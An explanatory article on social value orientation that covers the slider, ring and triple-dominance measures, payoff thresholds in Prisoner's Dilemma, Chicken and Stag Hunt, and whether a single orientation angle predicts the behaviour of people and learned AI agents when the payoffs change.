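# Measuring social value orientation in learned AI agents across payoff structures

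## What is social value orientation, and how is it measured?

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists developed it from the 1960s onwards because people in experimental games repeatedly departed from self-interest, and measuring their concern for the other player explained part of the departure. Some computer scientists now write an orientation into the reward used to train an artificial agent, while others give the psychologists' questionnaire to a language model and score its answers as they would a person's. How well SVO works for AI agents depends on what it captures and whether it still predicts choices when the game changes.

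Counting how often an agent cooperates will not settle its orientation. Suppose that two agents, A and B, each play many rounds of the same game with a partner. In every round both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and they collect the points in this table (the agent's own points come first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
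| **Agent defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose agents A and B each play with a partner that cooperates until the agent defects, and defects from then on. Agent A cooperates because it values the partner's points as highly as its own. Agent B gives the partner's points no weight, but cooperates because it earns more points that way. Three rounds of mutual cooperation bring it 24 points, while three rounds of defection bring it 20 (12, then 4, then 4). The two agents' records of play are identical. If they are told that the next round is the last, so that defecting can have no later consequences, B defects while A still cooperates. The same ambiguity exists in people. *How the shadow of the future might promote cooperation*, by Van Lange, Klapwijk and Van Munster, examines whether the prospect of meeting again raises cooperation among people who already care about the other, among those who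 mainly look after themselves, or among both.

The payoff matrix above shows what each player receives for each combination of actions. It describes a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 8 each to 4 each) and partly conflict (each would like to be the one who gets 12). Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. When T > R > P > S, as here, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma; other orderings define other games. Muller (1989) explains that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the better reply to whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

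A and B stand in for learned agents, systems whose behaviour comes from training. These include reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, and language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Training gives an agent a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions. The policies of A and B choose the same actions in every situation until the last round is announced. Researchers may use "orientation" to mean a weight that the designer wrote into an agent's reward (a built-in orientation), a score from its answers to a test (an elicited orientation), or a weight estimated from its play (an inferred orientation). These numbers may differ, even for the same agent.

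### An orientation as an angle

In 1968, the American psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock found a way to tell people's motives apart by removing the partner's decision. In their "decomposed game", one person chooses between fixed allocations, for instance 100 points for herself and 50 for a stranger, or 85 for each, and the stranger receives the result. Because the stranger makes no decision, the chooser's guesses about what the stranger will do cannot affect her choice. Messick and McClintock classified choosers by whether they seemed to maximise their own points, the joint total, or their lead over the other person.

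The continuous scale came from Griesinger and Livingston (1973), in *Toward a model of interpersonal motivation in experimental games*. They gave choices in decomposed games a geometric model with a single parameter, the relative weights that a person assigns to her own and the other's outcomes, and the older categories turned out to be particular values of it. Picture a plane with the chooser's outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. An orientation is a direction in that plane, and the angle θ between that direction and the horizontal axis is the SVO angle. The person prefers whichever allocation lies furthest along her direction, which amounts to choosing the highest value of

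u = own · cos θ + other · sin θ

At θ = 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the chooser's own outcome counts. At 45° the two weights are equal and she maximises the total. At 90° only the other's outcome counts. A negative angle gives the other's outcome a negative weight, and at −45° she maximises her own outcome minus the other's. For the pair of allocations above, taking 85 each gives her 15 fewer points and the other 35 more, so she switches to the equal split once tan θ exceeds 15/35, at about 23.2°. Narrow self-interest, the standard assumption of economic theory, is the orientation at 0°. In *Social Value Orientation*, Murphy and Ackermann grant that this assumption is precise and powerful, but call it "often simply wrong" as a description of people.

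The circle extends past altruism, at 90°, to directions in which a person prefers a lower payoff for herself. In *Social Propensities*, MacCoun and Polcz (2017) label these regions with words such as "martyr" and "masochistic", but they dislike such trait words and prefer the strategy names MaxOwn, MaxJoint and MaxRel (for relative gain). MaxJoint means only that the two outcomes get equal weight, without the many connotations that "prosocial" has in ordinary speech. Strategy names are probably better for learned agents too, since a trait word implies much more about an agent than a set of allocation choices can support.

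Two older tests are still in use. The ring measure goes back to Liebrand (1984), *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*. It uses 24 evenly spaced points on a circle around (0, 0), and the subject makes 24 choices between neighbouring points. Adding up the chosen points gives an arrow whose angle is the SVO angle and whose length shows how consistently the subject chose. The triple-dominance measure, for which researchers usually cite Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, is shorter. Each of its nine items has one option that is best for the subject, one that gives the largest total, and one that gives the subject the largest lead over the other person. A subject who picks the same kind of option at least six times gets that label, so the test yields a category but no angle. MacCoun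 and Polcz point out that neither test can separate a wish for a large total from a wish for equal shares.

### The slider measure

Most work on social value orientation in language models has borrowed the slider measure from *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011). The measure starts from four points, each about 50 points away from the centre (50, 50). The altruist's point gives 50 to oneself and 100 to the other person, the prosocial point gives 85 to each, the individualist's gives 100 to oneself and 50 to the other, and the competitor's gives 85 to oneself and 15 to the other. Six lines join the four points, and each line is an item. On paper, a subject sees nine allocations spaced along the line and marks the one she likes best. On the line from 100/50 to 50/100, for example, each step moves six or seven points from the subject to the other person,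 and the fifth allocation is the equal split, 75 each.

To score the test, one averages what the subject gave herself over the six items, averages what she gave the other, subtracts 50 from both means and takes the angle:

SVO angle = arctan( (mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50) )

The table below scores two imaginary respondents. The own-maximiser always takes the most points for itself, and the equaliser always takes the allocation with the smallest gap between the two people. Items are numbered as in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), which gives the items to language models and prints all nine options for each. Item 5 in that paper is item 1 in the original.

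| Item | Line of options (self/other) | Own-maximiser | Equaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100/50 to 50/100 | 100/50 | 75/75 |
| 2 | 85/15 to 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 3 | 50/100 to 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 4 | 50/100 to 85/15 | 85/15 | 63/68 |
| 5 | 85/85 to 85/15 | 85/85 to 85/15 (tie) | 85/85 |
| 6 | 100/50 to 85/85 | 100/50 | 85/85 |
| Mean | | 92.5 / between 44.2 and 55.8 | 82.2 / 74.7 |

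Unlike the other items, item 5 gives the subject 85 points whichever option they choose, so an own-maximiser has no reason to prefer one over another. If it gives the other person 85, the mean for the other is 55.8 and the angle is arctan(5.8/42.5), or 7.8°. If it gives the other person 15, the angle is −7.8°, and the middle option, 85/50, makes it exactly 0°. A purely self-interested respondent can therefore score anywhere from −7.8° to 7.8° depending on this one choice. People do not seem to break the tie at random. The most common score that Murphy and colleagues found was 7.82°, which results from maximising one's own payoff and giving the other person as much as possible when that doesn't reduce it.

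The equaliser's angle is arctan(24.7/32.2), about 37.5°. A respondent who maximises the total scores between 37.1° and 52.9°, depending on their answer to item 1, where every option adds up to 150. A mild preference for equality and a preference for the largest total can therefore produce nearly the same angle from different answers. Murphy and colleagues wrote nine further items to tell these motives apart. The options in each item lie on a line that crosses the diagonal of equal shares. An equaliser chooses the crossing point, while a total-maximiser chooses an end of the line. Among 79 people with consistently prosocial answers, 54% were closer to the equaliser and 45% to the total-maximiser. The nine items are optional, and a study that reports only the angle loses this distinction.

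Murphy and colleagues also define categories, with cut-offs halfway between the scores of the ideal types. A perfect competitor scores −16.26° and the lowest-scoring own-maximiser −7.82°, so the cut-off between competitors and individualists is −12.04°. Individualists score from −12.04° to 22.45°, prosocials from 22.45° to 57.15°, and altruists above 57.15°. The cut-offs look odd because the six items cover the circle unevenly. Even a perfect altruist, whose θ is 90°, scores only 61.39°. Murphy and colleagues advise against using the categories because they discard information.

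The gap between the altruist's 90° and 61.39° reflects a more general problem with comparing built-in and elicited orientations, which is that a slider score does not estimate the θ in the formula for u. The options in each item lie on a straight line, so a fixed weighting of the two outcomes is highest at one end, or equal everywhere in the case of a tie. An agent that follows the formula exactly therefore always picks an end, and its score can take only a few values. Across the six items, every θ from just above 0° to 22.4° gives a score of 7.8°, every θ from 23.2° to 45° gives 37.1°, and every θ from 45° to 66.8° gives 52.9°. Agents built with θ = 5° and θ = 20° should therefore get the same slider score. An agent with θ = −15° scores −7.8° and is labelled "individualist", even though it would give up a little of its own outcome to reduce the other's. The ring measure is better on this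 point, because a perfectly consistent agent scores at whichever of the 24 points is nearest its θ, which is at most 7.5° away.

The slider is still a reasonable test for people. Human subjects do choose points in the middle of the lines, and these choices produce the gradations in their scores. But they reflect something other than a fixed weight on the other person's payoff: a preference for equal shares, a sense that each extra point matters less, a compromise, or inattention. The angle combines all of these into one number.

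### What the test takes for granted

A slider score measures social value orientation only if the subject understands the allocations. Murphy and colleagues had people write down the two amounts next to their mark, which exposes anyone who misread the line. They also checked whether each set of answers implied a consistent ranking of the four points, and for 98% of their subjects it did. The scoring formula itself returns an angle for any six answers. Someone who picks options at random gives, on average, 80.1 points to herself and 62.6 to the other, which makes 22.7°, a quarter of a degree on the prosocial side of the cut-off. Someone who always takes the first option in the order that Saponara and colleagues print scores 30.5° and counts as prosocial, while someone who always takes the last scores 14.7° and counts as an individualist. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation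 with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent assessment, also found that random answers fall unevenly across the slider's categories. This is a minor problem with students, but when a subject's comprehension is in doubt, the angle is weak evidence until someone has checked the answers behind it.

The points also have to matter to the subject. In the 2011 experiment, each point was worth 50 Swiss centimes, so generosity could cost real money. A lottery picked four people per session, and the experimenters carried out one of each winner's decisions, paying both the winner and another randomly selected person. Winners earned 81.70 francs on average. Saponara and colleagues also tell the language model that its choice determines both participants' earnings, but a language model has nothing to spend. Its answer may still be informative about how it treats such trade-offs, but it doesn't show how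 much the model would give up, which is what the original scale was meant to measure. The case of a reinforcement learning agent is clearer, because points matter to it to the extent that they were part of its training reward.

The test also has to exclude agent B's kind of cooperation. If the recipient could respond, or if others could see and remember the choice, an own-maximiser might give generously to increase its own later payoff. Murphy and colleagues promised confidentiality and drew the recipient at random, so that giving brought no return. Human subjects may or may not believe that promise. Its effect is less clear on a policy trained in an environment where the same partners came back every round, because such a policy may have learned to give without any representation of why giving increased its payoff.

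The least visible assumption in the slider formula is that 50 points is the neutral outcome, with more counting as a gain and less as a loss. The formula builds this in by subtracting 50 from both means. The ring measure, by contrast, is centred at (0, 0) and includes negative amounts. Without the subtraction, the own-maximiser in the table, with 92.5 for itself and between 44.2 and 55.8 for the other, would score between 25.5° and 31.1°, which is inside the prosocial band. If 50 points were added to every amount in the test, a subject who follows the weighted sum u would make exactly the same choices, but the scoring rule would return a different angle unless its centre were moved by the same amount. Anyone who applies the slider formula to allocations from another game, where 50 has no special meaning, therefore has to specify which amount is neutral.

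### From the test to a game

A distinction from interdependence theory, Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's psychological adaptation of game theory, links allocation tests to behaviour in games. The given matrix contains the payoffs as the rules set them, and the effective matrix (their "transformed" one) contains the same payoffs as the player values them. MacCoun and Polcz illustrate the distinction with the Prisoner's Dilemma of agents A and B. For a player who weights both outcomes equally, each cell becomes the sum of its two numbers, which is 16 for mutual cooperation, 12 when only one player cooperates, and 8 for mutual defection. Cooperating now brings 4 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. Agent A therefore has no temptation to resist when it cooperates in the last round, and a player who maximises u is as consistent as one who maximises money. The effective matrix depends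 on the given payoffs as much as on θ, so a fixed orientation need not produce a fixed rate of cooperation.

Reciprocity, inequality aversion and expectations can also make an agent more or less cooperative, but they are distinct from the weight it places on the other's outcome. Reciprocity is a change in a person's preferences in response to what she learns about the other's intentions or past behaviour. In *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) set out to disentangle it from SVO experimentally. Inequality aversion is a dislike of the gap between two outcomes, whoever is ahead. Charness and Rabin (2002) found that their subjects cared less about narrowing gaps than about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off. Expectations are beliefs about what the other player will do. Two agents with the same θ can act differently in a game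 if only one of them expects its partner to cooperate.

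## What should a fixed orientation predict when the payoffs change?

An agent with a fixed θ may cooperate in one game and defect in the next, because the effective matrix depends on the given payoffs as well as on θ. A drop in the agent's cooperation rate therefore doesn't show, by itself, that its orientation has changed. To test for a change, one first has to work out how an agent with a fixed θ would behave in each game.

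In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement learning agents with different built-in orientations on games with the payoffs below. The agent's own payoff comes first.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Agent cooperates, partner defects** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 0, 2 |
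| **Agent defects, partner cooperates** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while a hunter who defects gets a smaller but certain catch. Even a purely self-interested agent, at 0°, behaves differently in each game. It always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, does the opposite of its partner in Chicken, and does the same as its partner in the Stag Hunt.

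### From a weight to a threshold

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner cooperates, the agent's weighted sum u is 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ for cooperating and 5 cos θ + 0 sin θ for defecting. Cooperating is better when 3 sin θ > 2 cos θ, so when tan θ > 2/3, or θ is above 33.7°. If the partner defects, u is 0 cos θ + 5 sin θ for cooperating and cos θ + sin θ for defecting. Cooperating is then better when 4 sin θ > cos θ, so when tan θ > 1/4, or θ is above 14.0°.

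In both cases the tangent of the threshold is what cooperating costs the agent divided by what it brings the partner. It costs 2 and brings 3 if the partner cooperates, and costs 1 and brings 4 if the partner defects. In terms of the four payoffs, and for angles between −90° and 90°, cooperation pays

- with a cooperator, if tan θ > (T − R) / (R − S)
- with a defector, if tan θ > (P − S) / (T − P)

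as long as the amounts below the line are positive.

Below 14.0°, the agent always defects in this game, and above 33.7° it always cooperates. Between the two thresholds it cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, as a selfish player does in Chicken. At tan θ = 0.5 (26.6°), the agent's effective payoffs, divided by cos θ, are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 for cooperating with a defector, and 1.5 for mutual defection, which is the order of payoffs in Chicken. The agent helps only the defector because doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, whereas helping a cooperator would lower its own by 2 and raise the other's by 3.

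The middle range differs across Prisoner's Dilemmas, depending on whether the incentive to defect is larger against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S). *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses separate indices for these incentives, called temptation and risk. If T − R is larger, as it is above, the middle range is a game of Chicken. If P − S is larger, the order of the thresholds reverses and the middle range is a Stag Hunt. In the game that agents A and B played, both differences are 4, so there is one threshold, at 26.6°, and no middle range.

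In Chicken, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 1, so the threshold for cooperating is tan θ = 2, or 63.4°. Cooperating with a defector saves the agent from the crash and gives the partner 5, so only an agent below −21.8° would defect. An agent at 45° maximises the total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always cooperates, like agent A, but in Chicken it defects against a cooperator, because 5 + 2 exceeds 3 + 3. Someone who saw only the moves might think the agent had become greedier, although it applied the same weights in both games.

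In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator is better for the agent when 4 cos θ + 4 sin θ > 2 cos θ, which holds for every θ above −26.6°. With a defector, cooperating is worth 2 sin θ and defecting is worth 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ. The partner gets 2 either way, but the agent loses 2 points by cooperating, so defecting is better for every θ below 90°. For every angle between −26.6° and 90°, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, in which neither player gains by switching alone.

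The table combines these thresholds. Each entry gives the agent's reply to a cooperator, then its reply to a defector (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| θ | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −26.6° | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| −26.6° to −21.8° | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| −21.8° to 14.0° | D, D | D, C | C, D |
| 14.0° to 33.7° | D, C | D, C | C, D |
| 33.7° to 63.4° | C, C | D, C | C, D |
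| 63.4° to 90° | C, C | C, C | C, D |

Constant behaviour is rare. An agent that defects in every game is spiteful (θ below −26.6°) rather than selfish, because a selfish agent would swerve in Chicken when its partner defects and hunt the stag in Stag Hunt when its partner cooperates. An agent that cooperates in every game matches no row of the table. It may have learned a habit of cooperating, which a fixed weight on its partner's outcome doesn't explain.

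### What the agent expects

The thresholds assume that the agent knows its partner's move. When both choose at the same moment, it has to act on a belief. Let p be the probability it assigns to the partner's cooperation in the Stag Hunt, and write t for tan θ. After dividing by cos θ,

- cooperating is worth p(4 + 4t) + (1 − p)(2t)
- defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p)(2 + 2t)

An agent hunts the stag when 4p(1 + t) > 2, which gives p > 1/(2(1 + t)), where p is the probability it assigns to cooperation. At 0° it needs a probability above 0.5, and at 45° it needs one above 0.25. A larger angle lowers the required probability, but doesn't by itself determine what the agent does. An agent at 0° that expects cooperation with probability 0.6 hunts the stag, while an agent at 45° that expects it with probability 0.2 does not, so ranking the two by their moves would reverse the order of their orientations.

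In Chicken, optimism about the partner favours defection. By the same calculation, an agent should cooperate when p is *below* (2 + 5t)/(4(1 + t)), which is 0.5 at 0° and 0.875 at 45°. The agent at 45°, which maximises the total payoff, therefore exploits its partner only if it thinks the probability that the partner will swerve is above 0.875. If an agent becomes more optimistic while its θ stays the same, it may start cooperating in the Stag Hunt and stop cooperating in Chicken.

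An experimenter therefore has to measure players' expectations along with their orientation. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, some subjects moved first and others responded. Given how the responders actually behaved, 27% of first movers chose an action that lowered their own expected earnings, but some may simply have guessed wrong about the responders. An experimenter can ask each player for a prediction before the move, or tell the player what the partner has done and record the reply. A language model can give a prediction when asked, but a reinforcement learning policy usually has no output for predictions, so the second method is the practical one.

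### A test for a single angle

When the agent replies to known moves, we can use the table to test whether a fixed orientation explains its choices. Each reply confines θ to one side of a threshold, and several replies together confine it to an interval. We can then use the interval from one game to predict replies in the next. This is a simple case of held-out prediction, which tests a fitted model on choices that were not used to fit it. If the replies across all the games rule out every angle, no single θ fits the agent.

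Suppose that agent X cooperates with both cooperators and defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its θ must be above 33.7°. If its orientation is fixed, X should swerve for a defector in Chicken and copy its partner in the Stag Hunt, but this range doesn't determine how it should respond to a cooperator in Chicken. Suppose both predictions hold, and X defects against the cooperator in Chicken. That defection puts θ below 63.4°. X passes because every angle from 33.7° to 63.4° is consistent with its choices in all three games, and the new upper limit narrows the range left by the first game.

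Agent Y defects on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which puts its θ below 33.7°. It should then also defect on a cooperator in Chicken, where cooperating requires a θ of at least 63.4°, but it cooperates. No single θ fits both choices, so Y fails the test. Both agents changed their reply to a cooperator between the two games, X from cooperation to defection and Y from defection to cooperation. These changes would look equally large in a comparison of cooperation rates, but only Y's is evidence against a stable orientation.

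Two binary replies in each of three games make 64 possible patterns, and only the six in the table fit an angle between −90° and 90°. An agent that replied at random would therefore pass about 9% of the time. The Stag Hunt adds little to the test, because nearly every plausible orientation implies the same replies there. The test is also coarse, since an agent at −15° and one at 10° make identical choices in all three games. Narrowing an interval requires a game whose threshold falls inside it. The game of agents A and B, with its threshold at 26.6°, would split the range from 14.0° to 33.7°.

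In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the second mover sees the first mover's choice before replying. Each subject gave a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection in eight games, with no feedback between them. The payoff for mutual cooperation, R, was always 500, while the other payoffs varied. The threshold for returning cooperation was lowest, at 11.8°, where defecting on a cooperator raised the second mover's payoff by 100 and lowered the first mover's by 480. It was highest, at 43.2°, where defecting raised the second mover's payoff by 300 and lowered the first mover's by 320. Anyone whose θ lies between those two angles should change their reply to cooperation at least once across the eight games.

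More than 70% of the subjects changed strategy at least once. Conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if and only if the first mover did, was more common when defecting gained the subjects less and when it hurt the first mover more. A fixed weight predicts both shifts in replies to cooperation. But Baader and colleagues point out that selfish people would show the same pattern if they made mistakes more often when those mistakes lost them less.

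The interval test has the same weakness in the other direction, since one slip can empty the interval of an agent whose orientation is perfectly stable. A more forgiving version makes choices probabilistic. Charness and Rabin assume that the chance of choosing action 1 over action 2 is

e^(γu₁) / (e^(γu₁) + e^(γu₂))

where γ measures precision. At γ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as γ grows the agent almost always picks the action it values more. In a second experiment, with 64 games, Baader and colleagues estimated noise and social preferences together for individual second movers. For 66% of all second movers they found a significantly positive weight on the other's payoff. Another 12% always answered cooperation by maximising their own payoff, and 6% always returned it. This makes selfishness plus noise an unlikely account of most subjects, though it doesn't show that one angle is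 enough to describe them.

The results from the eight games suggest that it is not. In three of them, T − R was larger than P − S, so anyone with a θ high enough to return cooperation would also cooperate with a defector. No value of θ can make a person conditionally cooperative in those games. Yet in every game, at least 27% of subjects were conditionally cooperative. Random answers would produce this pattern a quarter of the time, so noise may account for part of the result, but well-known motives that θ leaves out would also produce it.

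### What one angle leaves out

One such motive is inequality aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, write for two players as

U = own − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0)

The parameter α is the loss per point of being behind, and β is the loss per point of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1.

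Take an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6, both among the values that Fehr and Schmidt use to describe their subjects. Its effective payoffs in two of the games are these:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
| **Agent cooperates, partner defects** | 0 − 5 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **Agent defects, partner cooperates** | 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 | 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.2 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 0 |

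In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent cooperates with a cooperator because that gives it a utility of 3 rather than 2. An observer who describes the agent by an angle θ would infer that θ is above 33.7°. In Chicken, the agent crashes rather than swerves against a defector, because crashing gives it 0 and swerving gives it −1. The observer would now infer that θ is below −21.8°. The agent looks prosocial in the first game and competitive in the second, although α and β are the same in both. Its utilities turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt and Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

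Rearranging the utility shows where the two angles come from. When the agent is ahead, U equals (1 − β) · own + β · other, a weighted sum with tan θ = β/(1 − β), or 56.3° in the example. When it is behind, U equals (1 + α) · own − α · other, so tan θ = −α/(1 + α), or −26.6°. In all three games, an agent replying to a cooperator chooses between being level and being ahead, and an agent replying to a defector chooses between being level and being behind. One can therefore run the interval test separately on each set of replies, and the agent passes both tests. Failing the test for a single angle rules out that single angle, but the agent may still have stable preferences.

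Inequality-averse agents also behave differently when payoffs change. Fehr and Schmidt apply their model to a public good game in which each unit contributed returns *a* units to every member of the group, with *a* below 1. A player with *a* + β < 1 never contributes, so someone with β = 0.6 contributes nothing at *a* = 0.3 but may contribute at *a* = 0.75. In an experiment by Isaac and Walker that used those two returns, 83% of players contributed nothing in the final period at *a* = 0.3, compared with 57% at *a* = 0.75. Contributions also depend on the rest of the group. With four players and *a* = 0.5, one player who is known never to contribute is enough to stop the other three from contributing, however much they dislike being ahead.

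Charness and Rabin use a more general form:

U = (1 − w) · own + w · other

The weight w on the partner's payoff equals ρ when the agent is ahead and σ when it is behind, and it drops by κ if the partner has misbehaved. (Charness and Rabin write κ as θ, which is unrelated to the SVO angle.) Setting ρ = β, σ = −α and κ = 0 gives the Fehr–Schmidt utility. Setting ρ = σ and κ = 0 gives a single fixed angle whose tangent is w/(1 − w).

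The version with one weight, fitted to 903 choices by responders, gives w = 0.212, or 15.1°. The full model fits far better and gives ρ = 0.424 and σ = 0.023, which correspond to 36.4° when the responder is ahead and 1.3° when behind. The 15.1° is therefore a kind of average that describes neither situation and depends on how many of the games put the responder ahead. Charness and Rabin warn that the choice of games influences such estimates. They also pooled all subjects, so the two weights needn't describe any particular person. The sign of σ is also uncertain. Fehr and Schmidt's model requires it to be zero or negative, whereas in these data it is close to zero, so the agent in the table that crashes because it dislikes being behind may be a less common type than their theory suggests.

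Reciprocity is harder to separate from the rest, because in the games above the partner who ends up ahead of the agent is also the one who has just defected. Charness and Rabin addressed this by offering the same choice after different histories. The responder could take 400 for each player, or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. Giving up 25 points to bring the other player 350 requires a θ of only 4.1°. When the other player had made no earlier move, about half the responders accepted the sacrifice (48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley). When the other player had first turned down an outcome of 550 each, only 7% in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley accepted it. The payoffs were identical, so any model based only on payoffs, with one angle or two, predicts no difference. An agent's orientation can therefore appear to shift between two games because its partner treated it differently in them.

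### When the same partners meet again

*Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from the retaliation and cooperation that arise in repeated games, where players expect to gain from them later. Expected gains of this kind hid the difference between agents A and B until the last round. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability δ of another round, and that the partner cooperates until the agent defects and defects for ever after. For a selfish agent, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and immediate defection 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if δ is at least 0.5. For an agent with a weight on the partner's payoff, the three values in the comparison become 3 + 3t, 5 and 1 + t, and the condition is

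δ ≥ (2 − 3t) / (4 − t)

for angles up to 14.0°, beyond which the agent would not join in the mutual defection. At 10° the required δ falls to 0.38, and at −10° it rises to 0.61. Orientation therefore makes a visible difference when δ is somewhere near those values. When another round is almost certain, agents at −10°, 0° and 45° all cooperate with this partner. Moisan, Ten Brincke and colleagues (2018), in *Not all Prisoner's Dilemma games are equal*, who had people choose repeatedly in a collection of Prisoner's Dilemmas, report a region of games in which cooperation doesn't depend on social preferences. In other regions nice people can be exploited, or being nice consistently pays off.

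In repeated games, steady cooperation can also be the wrong behavior to look for. Two players who take turns swerving in Chicken average 3.5 points each per round, compared with 3 if both always swerve. Taking turns is therefore better than always swerving for both a selfish pair and a pair at 45°, and each player in either pair would cooperate half the time.

The single-round thresholds hold only when a choice has no later consequences. Applying the interval test to the rounds that agents A and B played before the last one would put B's θ above 26.6°, although its true value is 0°.

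## Do people's measured orientations hold from one game to another?

Psychologists designed the tests of orientation for people, so human results are the standard for learned agents. A person's orientation can be stable in one sense but not another. She may get the same slider score next year, get the same angle from the ring measure as from the slider, or give her partner's payoff the same weight after the payoffs change. Researchers have plenty of data on repeated tests, but much less on whether a person applies the same weight in a different game.

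### The same test, weeks or years later

Much of the evidence is reported as correlations. A correlation of 1 between two rounds of testing would mean that the second scores rise in an exact straight line with the first, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the first scores don't help predict the second. When Murphy and colleagues gave 46 students the slider twice, one week apart, the correlation was 0.915, and 41 of the 46 stayed in the same category. The correlation for the ring measure was only 0.599, over two weeks.

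Slider and ring angles from the same people correlated at about 0.65 on average, and most of the disagreement seems to come from the ring measure's unreliability. Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. If the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, that correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their retest correlations. Those are 0.915 for the slider and 0.599 for the ring measure, so the limit is √(0.915 × 0.599), or 0.74. Category labels are less stable than angles, since the slider and the triple-dominance measure put the same person in the same category 74% of the time.

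The figure of 0.915 is probably too high to expect in general. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed a panel of American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, from 2015 to 2019, beginning with 1,009 people. Slider scores correlated at 0.79 after one week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Between 14% and 22% of participants changed category, depending on which two waves were compared. The average angle fell by about 0.6° a year, much smaller than the standard deviation of 14° between people.

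Answers were more stable on some items than on others. Answers to the item that runs from the altruist's point to the competitor's correlated at 0.57 after two years, compared with only 0.26 for the item between the individualist's point and the competitor's. Frei and colleagues conclude that people are consistent about whether to consider the other person, and less consistent about how much. Part of the difference may be statistical, since very few people are competitive and correlations tend to be low when nearly everyone gives much the same answer.

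Choices in games were less stable than slider scores. Over two years, the correlation was 0.45 for the Dictator Game, in which one person divides 100 points with another who has no say, and 0.33 for a single choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. That Prisoner's Dilemma paid 60 each for mutual cooperation and 20 each for mutual defection. When only one player cooperated, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 0. These payoffs are 20 times those in the Prisoner's Dilemma analysed above, so anyone with a θ between 14.0° and 33.7° may change her choice because her expectations of the other player have changed, even if her θ has not. The correlation of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that orientations change.

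### From a score to a single choice

In a second study, Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the slider and then play one anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma for money. People with higher angles were more likely to cooperate, with a correlation of 0.239. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) pooled earlier studies in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* and found an average correlation of 0.30. Their meta-analysis predates the slider, so it summarises the older tests. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in studies that did, so tests on subjects with nothing to lose may overstate how strongly orientation is related to cooperation.

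The kind of game mattered less. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation between orientation and cooperation of 0.29 in give-some games, where players contribute to others, and 0.22 in take-some games, where they draw on a shared resource. They had expected orientation to matter more in one-shot games than in repeated ones, presumably because repetition gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, but the data did not support this.

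A correlation of 0.23 between orientation and cooperation allows only modest prediction of individual choices. If half the people in an experiment are prosocial and half of all choices are cooperative, 61.5% of the prosocials cooperate, compared with 38.5% of the others. Someone who guesses each choice from the player's orientation will then be right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the payoffs change so that 80% of people cooperate, and the correlation is still 0.23, about 89% of prosocials and 71% of the others cooperate. Cooperation is then the best guess for everyone, and knowing a person's orientation doesn't improve it. The groups still differ on average, and that difference could matter a good deal to someone choosing partners for a long project or predicting the behaviour of a large population.

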